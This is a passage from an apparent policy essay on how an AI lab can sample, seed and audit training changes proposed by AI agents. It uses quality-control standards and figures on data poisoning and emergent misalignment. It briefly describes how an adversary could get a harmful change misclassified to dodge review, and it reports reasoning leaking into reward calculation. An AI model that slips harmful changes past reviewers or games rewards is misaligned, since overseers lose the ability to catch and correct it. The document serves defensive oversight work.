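Understanding the code doesn't tell anyone how the trained model will behave. A researcher can understand every line of a reward function and still not foresee behaviour like the goblins. Researchers can also make outcome tests much harder to fool by checking results in ways that the agents did not practise on. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) offers some support for this. AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and the researchers then checked the best methods on a separate benchmark and in open-ended audits of the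 model's behaviour. Anthropic reports that the improvements also held on a model 4.5 times larger.

This is good evidence that outcome tests can work for failures researchers already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence that they work for failures they don't yet know about. Anthropic acknowledges that the audits are only proxies for real misalignment, that the methods may have harmed abilities nobody measured, and that the improvements might not survive extensive further training.

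Both sides are right about different changes. When nobody can see a dataset's effect by reading it, the lab has to rely on outcomes. But it can trust those outcomes only if people understand the evaluation code and know what the tests leave out. People should also spend time using the trained model, since the expert testers' impressions came closer to revealing GPT-4o's sycophancy than the scores did.

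### Trial runs, holds and checkpoints

Some harmful changes will pass both reading and testing. The lab can still limit how much they affect.

**A small trial run** trains a cheaper model, or trains the real one briefly, before the full run begins. Using a small random slice of the planned data can hide a problem. If 250 bad documents are enough to cause harm, a 1% slice contains only two or three of them, far fewer than the 100 that had no effect in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Testing the new data alone can also fail, because some effects appear only when it is mixed with other data. A better trial includes all of the new data and much of the existing data that most resembles it. The trial can start from a partly trained model. Souly and colleagues also tested this setup and again found that the number of bad documents mattered more than their share.

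A hold delays an expensive or irreversible step until the lab has finished its reviews and tests. Suppose a full run costs $20 million and a three-day hold leaves $600,000 of computing time idle. The hold saves money on average if it has more than a 3% chance of preventing a complete restart. It could cost less than $600,000, because the computers can do other work during the hold.

A lab could also delay a training run while it investigates strange behaviour in an earlier model. OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it had found out why earlier models mentioned goblins so often, and the new model did the same. A delay of months would have been excessive for goblins, but it might be justified if the unexplained behaviour were deception.

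A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model. If the lab discovers a harmful change, it can return to the last checkpoint before that change took effect and train again without it, but only if the log records when each change or dataset entered the run. The later a dataset enters, the less training the lab has to repeat if it removes that dataset, so it makes sense to add the least trusted data late where the training plan allows it.

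Checkpoints also make it easier to find a cause. If an unwanted behaviour persists once it appears, the lab can use bisection to find when it first appeared by testing only six of 64 saved copies, without any new training. The lab can then concentrate on what entered the run around that time.

Further training on good data may sometimes be enough to fix a misaligned model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 35 training steps on correct health data reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%. But the same study found a warning signal inside models that still scored 0% on misalignment tests, so a low score after retraining doesn't prove the problem is gone. If the harm is serious, returning to a clean checkpoint is safer.

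## A worked weekly review plan and the signs that it is failing

The invented lab can now combine these methods into one week's work. Of its 5,000 changes, 100 are critical. A risk score ranks the other 4,900, and the 500 with the highest scores form a second group, which leaves 4,400. The lab divides its 250 reviews like this:

- 100 go to the critical changes, so that people read every one.
- 80 go to a random selection from the 500 changes with high scores.
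- 50 go to a random selection from the other 4,400.
- 20 go to seeded faults.

### The week in order

1. The lab closes the lot and logs everything in it.
2. It sorts the changes into harm classes by written rules and treats doubtful cases as critical. It calculates risk scores only afterwards, so a low score can't take a change out of the critical class.
3. It records each change's chance of selection, then draws the sample using random numbers that did not exist before the lot closed.
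4. A small team mixes in the 20 seeds. Reviewers see neither the scores nor which changes are seeds.
5. Reviewers record a verdict on each change and note which harm class they would have put it in.
6. A second person checks any change that a reviewer calls dangerous. One confirmed case stops the run. Fifteen or more ordinary faults hold it until someone finds the reason.
7. If the lot passes, the lab repairs the faults it found, tests a small model trained on the whole week's changes, and starts the full run.

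The limit of fifteen depends on how many faults the lab expects to find. Suppose the week's 100 ordinary faults include 5 in critical changes, 45 in the high-score group and 50 in the rest. Reviewers who recognise 60% of the faults they read will find about 3 in the first group, 4.3 in the second and 0.3 in the third, or nearly eight a week in total. At that rate, they would find fifteen or more by chance in fewer than one week in 50. If the agents' fault rate doubled, they would find that many in more than half of weeks.

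Twenty seeds a week take up 8% of the reviews. That is a large share, but every figure in the plan depends on reviewer sensitivity, and 20 seeds are enough for the lab to notice a collapse in it quickly. Reviewers should catch about 12. An alarm set for seven or fewer catches would go off by chance in about 2% of weeks, and if sensitivity fell to 30%, it would go off in about three weeks out of four.

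### What the plan guarantees

The last two columns multiply the chance of being read by reviewer sensitivity.

| Group | Changes | Reviews | Chance of being read | Chance caught, 60% sensitivity | Chance caught, 30% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 100 | 100 | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| Critical, two independent readers | 100 | 200 | 100% | 84% | 51% |
| High score | 500 | 80 | 16% | 9.6% | 4.8% |
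| All others | 4,400 | 50 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Uniform sample, for comparison | 5,000 | 250 | 5% | 3% | 1.5% |

A sensitivity of 30% is plausible for subtle flaws in reward functions. At that rate, reviewers would miss seven in ten of the bad critical changes even though they read every critical change. To catch more, the lab has to give each critical change more time or another reader, because moving reviews between groups won't fix the problem.

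Adding a second reader for the critical group means 100 more reviews a week, which cost $30,000 at $300 each. If a bad critical change would cost $500 million, the second reading pays for itself when each change has more than about a 2.5-in-a-million chance of being that bad. This assumes that two readers catch 84% of bad changes, which holds only if their misses are independent.

The lab uses the 50 reviews of ordinary low-score changes to find out whether that group contains faults. If it contains 50 ordinary faults, reviewers have a 29% chance of catching at least one in a week, or 16% at the lower sensitivity. Over twelve weeks those chances rise to 98% and 87%, so the lab will probably learn within a quarter that such faults exist.

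### When a critical change is in the wrong group

The plan catches more dangerous changes than uniform sampling as long as most of them are in the critical class. If one in ten is misclassified among the 4,400, the average chance of catching a dangerous change falls from 60% to 54%, which is tolerable if the misclassification is accidental. But an adversary who can get a particular change misclassified lowers the chance of catching it from 60% to 0.7%, which is worse than the 3% from a uniform sample.

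People will also disagree in good faith about what counts as critical. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label 125 actions by coding agents. The three agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. Human reviewers may agree more or less, but a lab shouldn't expect clear boundaries between its classes.

The reviewers' own class judgements in step 5 provide a check on the lab's classification. If the lab wrongly puts ten critical changes a week among the 4,400, the random sample will include one of them about every nine weeks. That is slow, but a reviewer may notice that a change touches a reward function much more easily than they can find what is wrong with it. After one confirmed error, the lab should search the log for similar changes.

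### After a reviewer finds a dangerous change

*MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard for suppliers, requires a supplier that finds a single critical fault to keep the bad units from the customer, notify the customer's representative, find and correct the cause, inspect all available units, and keep records. The invented lab can do much the same.

When reviewers find a bad change, the first step is to block further changes from its source, which means the agent and any others that run the same model with the same instructions. A bad change in this week's lot has not reached the model yet, because nothing takes effect until the lot passes. The bigger worry is that earlier bad changes from the same source got through, and how many to expect depends on where reviewers found this one. Suppose a source submits one bad change every week. On average, fewer than one gets past reviewers before the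 first catch if all of them are critical, compared with about 146 if all of them are among the 4,400 changes that reviewers sample at random. Finding a bad change in the random sample therefore calls for a much longer search, even though it may turn out to be the only one.

If the source is an agent that proposed 100 changes a week for eight weeks, reading all 800 would occupy every reviewer for more than three weeks. Reviewers should begin with changes that affect a model now in training or in use, then read those that most resemble the bad change. An AI reviewer can help search the rest, but its approval is weak evidence if it runs on the same model as the source.

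If a bad change has already entered a training run, the lab goes back to the last checkpoint before it. Suppose the change entered a $20 million run a quarter of the way through, and reviewers find it at the three-quarter mark. Going back wastes about $10 million, so people will want to patch the model and carry on. The lab should decide beforehand which kinds of fault rule out patching.

Faults of this kind sometimes happen by accident. According to a summary on Webull, an investing site, Anthropic reported that its models' reasoning had leaked into the calculation of rewards in at least 2.7% of training episodes for two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A separate data bug taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours instead of teaching it to flag them. Anthropic fixed that bug during training.

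Every problem reviewers find should also become a new seeded fault and, where possible, an automatic test. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar practice. During limited internal use, a model built for very long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

Until the lab understands the cause, it should also read a larger random share of other agents' changes, since they may have the same fault. It needs to decide at the start what condition will end these measures, before pressure builds to lift them. After a series of outages in its online shop in March 2026, Amazon chose a fixed period of 90 days, during which engineers working on 335 critical systems needed two reviews and had to document each change before deploying it, NDTV reports. A fixed period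 is simple, but it can end before anyone has solved the problem.

*MIL-STD-1916* has a better rule for leaving tightened inspection. It requires the supplier to have corrected the cause, in addition to the usual five accepted lots in a row. The invented lab could require an explanation of the fault, a repair, and 99 clean reviews in a row from the blocked source. If reviews catch 60% of bad changes, 99 clean reviews would rule out a bad-change rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. The source's critical changes stay under full review permanently.

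The Amazon case also shows why the log should record who or what wrote each change. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents linked a trend of incidents to changes made with AI help. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents discussed involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is closer to the truth, but a lab with a complete log could check.

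### Who may relax a rate

Tightening oversight should be easy, so any reviewer should be able to hold a run. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) would also let reviewers stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back its actions. They point out that without those powers, people can approve changes but can't meaningfully intervene.

Relaxing inspection should be harder than tightening it, and the people who want changes merged should not make that decision. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) applies its conditions for reduced inspection to each class of defect separately, so a good record on minor defects does not justify reduced inspection for critical ones. *MIL-STD-1916* also requires that the customer be satisfied with the supplier's quality system and want the reduction.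 For products that inspectors check one by one, it requires a return to full inspection whenever production stops for more than three operating days, a rule that would also suit a lab resuming work after a pause.

Aviation offers a recent example of an outside authority controlling a rate. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) capped production at 38 a month. Boeing and the FAA agreed on six quality measures, which they check monthly before any increase, according to AirInsight, an aviation news site. Fortune (2025) reports that the FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 after its inspectors reviewed the production lines. By May 2026 Boeing was preparing for 47 after another review with the FAA, according to Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026).

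At the invented lab, the head of review could propose a lower rate, and someone outside research management, such as a board committee, could approve it. At Meta, by contrast, each part of the company sets its own thresholds. The lab should record:

- the old rate, the new one and the date the change expires
- who asked for it and who approved it
- the number of random reviews behind the decision, and what they found
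- how each figure in the guarantee table will change
- the result that would bring the old rate back

The evidence can take a long time to collect. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of some kind of change are bad, reviewers who catch 60% of bad changes need about 500 clean reviews (3/(0.6 × 0.01)). The weekly random sample of 50 would take ten weeks to supply that many, even if every change in it were of that kind. No realistic number of reviews can show that a kind of change is never dangerous, so a decision to move changes out of the critical class should rest on what they can affect, however good their record.

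### Accepting fewer changes when review is full

If agents propose 120 critical changes a week and reviewers can read only 100, 240 will be waiting after twelve weeks, and each new one will wait more than two weeks for review. Adams and colleagues report that some large groups at Meta had thousands of changes awaiting review, and that the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Reviewers under that pressure will probably read faster and miss more problems.

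Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. When proposals exceed it, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. Turan's simulation supports such a limit. Turan assumed that reviewers become less reliable after a certain number of cases, and found that sending them everything let more dangerous actions through than sending them a selection. The result follows directly from that assumption, and nobody has yet measured how fast people tire of this kind of work.

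Limiting the number of proposals helps more than the size of the cut suggests, because the critical group takes so much of the review budget. If the lab halves the number of changes of every kind, 50 reviews cover the critical ones, 40 maintain the 16% rate in the high-score group and 20 go to seeds, which leaves 140 reviews for the other 2,200 changes.

| Chance of catching one bad change, 60% sensitivity | Critical | High score | All others |
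|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 changes a week | 60% | 9.6% | 0.7% |
| 2,500 changes a week | 60% | 9.6% | 3.8% |
| 2,500 changes a week, two independent readers for critical ones | 84% | 9.6% | 2.5% |

Under the limit, the lab does without 2,500 changes a week. It would lose less than half the value if it dropped the least useful proposals first, and ordinary software firms that adopted coding agents submitted many more changes without finishing measurably more work. Hiring reviewers would still be cheaper where possible. To reach the same 3.8% without refusing any changes, the lab would need about 230 more reviews a week, costing $69,000, or roughly $28 for each change it would otherwise refuse. But a lab can't double its number of qualified reviewers in a month. A limit makes most sense as a temporary measure while the lab trains people, and as a permanent one for critical changes that nobody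 has time to read.

The obvious objection is that a lab holding back its own agents may fall behind rivals that don't, and if those rivals are less careful, the result could be more dangerous models. Labs do sometimes slow down anyway. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi reports that when OpenAI withdrew its long-running model for testing, an employee said this came at the expense of the company's internal acceleration. In another post, thezvi quotes the journalist Alex Heath's report that OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger run on hold while it added safeguards.

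Both of those pauses followed observed misbehaviour. A limit on proposals delays work every week, usually without any visible misbehaviour to justify it, so it will be harder to defend inside a company. Shepardson and Catchpole note for Reuters that planemakers receive most of an aircraft's price on delivery, so Boeing had strong reasons to build faster. It kept to the cap because a regulator had imposed it. No regulator limits how many training changes a lab may merge. The objection is therefore strongest when a lab acts alone, and weaker when the limit covers only critical changes, because that delays a small part of the work by a couple of weeks.

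### Signs that review is failing

Most warning signs also have an innocent explanation, so the lab needs a way to tell the two apart.

| Sign | It may be harmless if | It may be serious if | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | The agents make few mistakes | Reviewers have stopped reading closely | Compare with the share of seeds they catch and the time they spend |
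| Reviewers find nothing for months | Faults really have become rarer | The review or its records have broken down | Follow one seed from the queue to the final report |
| Reviewers miss more seeds | The new seeds are harder | Reviewers are tired, overloaded or losing skill | Plant some older seeds of known difficulty, then lighten the load |
| The critical group shrinks | Teams are working on other things | Teams relabel changes to avoid review | Have reviewers judge the class without seeing the label |
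| The backlog grows | A deadline caused a brief surge | Agents permanently outpace reviewers | Track the age of the oldest unread critical change |
| The lab loosens a threshold without random-sample evidence | It has other good evidence and has written it down | Speed now decides what people read | Ask how many random reviews support the change |

A high approval rate is normal even when reviewers are working well. In the example, they find about eight faults in 230 real changes, so they approve around 97% of them. The 20 seeds help show whether reviewers are being careful, because careful reviewers reject about 12 of them and careless ones reject hardly any.

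A week without findings also means different things in different groups. The 50 random reviews of low-score changes will find nothing in 71% of weeks, so the lab should suspect a problem only after about twelve empty weeks in a row, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Across all the reviews, even one week without a finding is very unlikely.

A detector also raises no alerts when someone has switched it off. Anthropic handled 133 million conversations with contractors while its filters for biological-weapons content were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company later found no evidence of misuse, Webull reports, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Similarly, a setting in the review system might let one team's changes bypass the queue. Seeds would reveal the bypass if they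 entered where agents submit their work, but not if they were placed directly in the reviewers' queue.

If 40 of the 100 critical changes moved into the ordinary group each week, the random sample would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them within five weeks. Signs of overload can appear earlier. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long approvals wait, how many approvals each person gives per hour, how long reviewers look at each item and how often they overrule the system. They warn that review can be overwhelmed long before any particular failure gets through.

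### Questions for an outside auditor

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The commitments are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports. An auditor who wants to know whether a lab's review of training changes works could ask:

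1. Does the log contain everything that entered the last training run? The auditor can pick files that the run loaded and trace each one back to an entry.
2. Can an outsider recompute last week's sample from the log and the random numbers?
3. How many approved critical changes turn out to be bad when experts have plenty of time to read them? ASTM calls the factory version of this test checking inspection. If the auditor's experts reread 50 and find nothing wrong, the share they would reject is probably below 6%.
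4. What is reviewer sensitivity for each kind of fault, and who wrote the seeds?
5. Do the lab's totals match its raw records? METR (2026), reviewing a risk report by Anthropic, found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.
6. Which kinds of change left the critical class in the past year, and who approved each move?
7. What random-sample evidence did the lab have the last time it lowered a review rate?
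8. When did a reviewer last stop a run, and how did managers respond?
9. After the last serious find, what did reviewers reread, and what ended the extra inspection?
10. What does the lab do when proposals exceed review capacity, and can a research manager override it?
11. What has the lab withheld from the auditor? Anthropic gave a Claude model internal access to check one of its risk reports. The model judged that an incident Anthropic had redacted in full was among the most informative, according to The Next Web.
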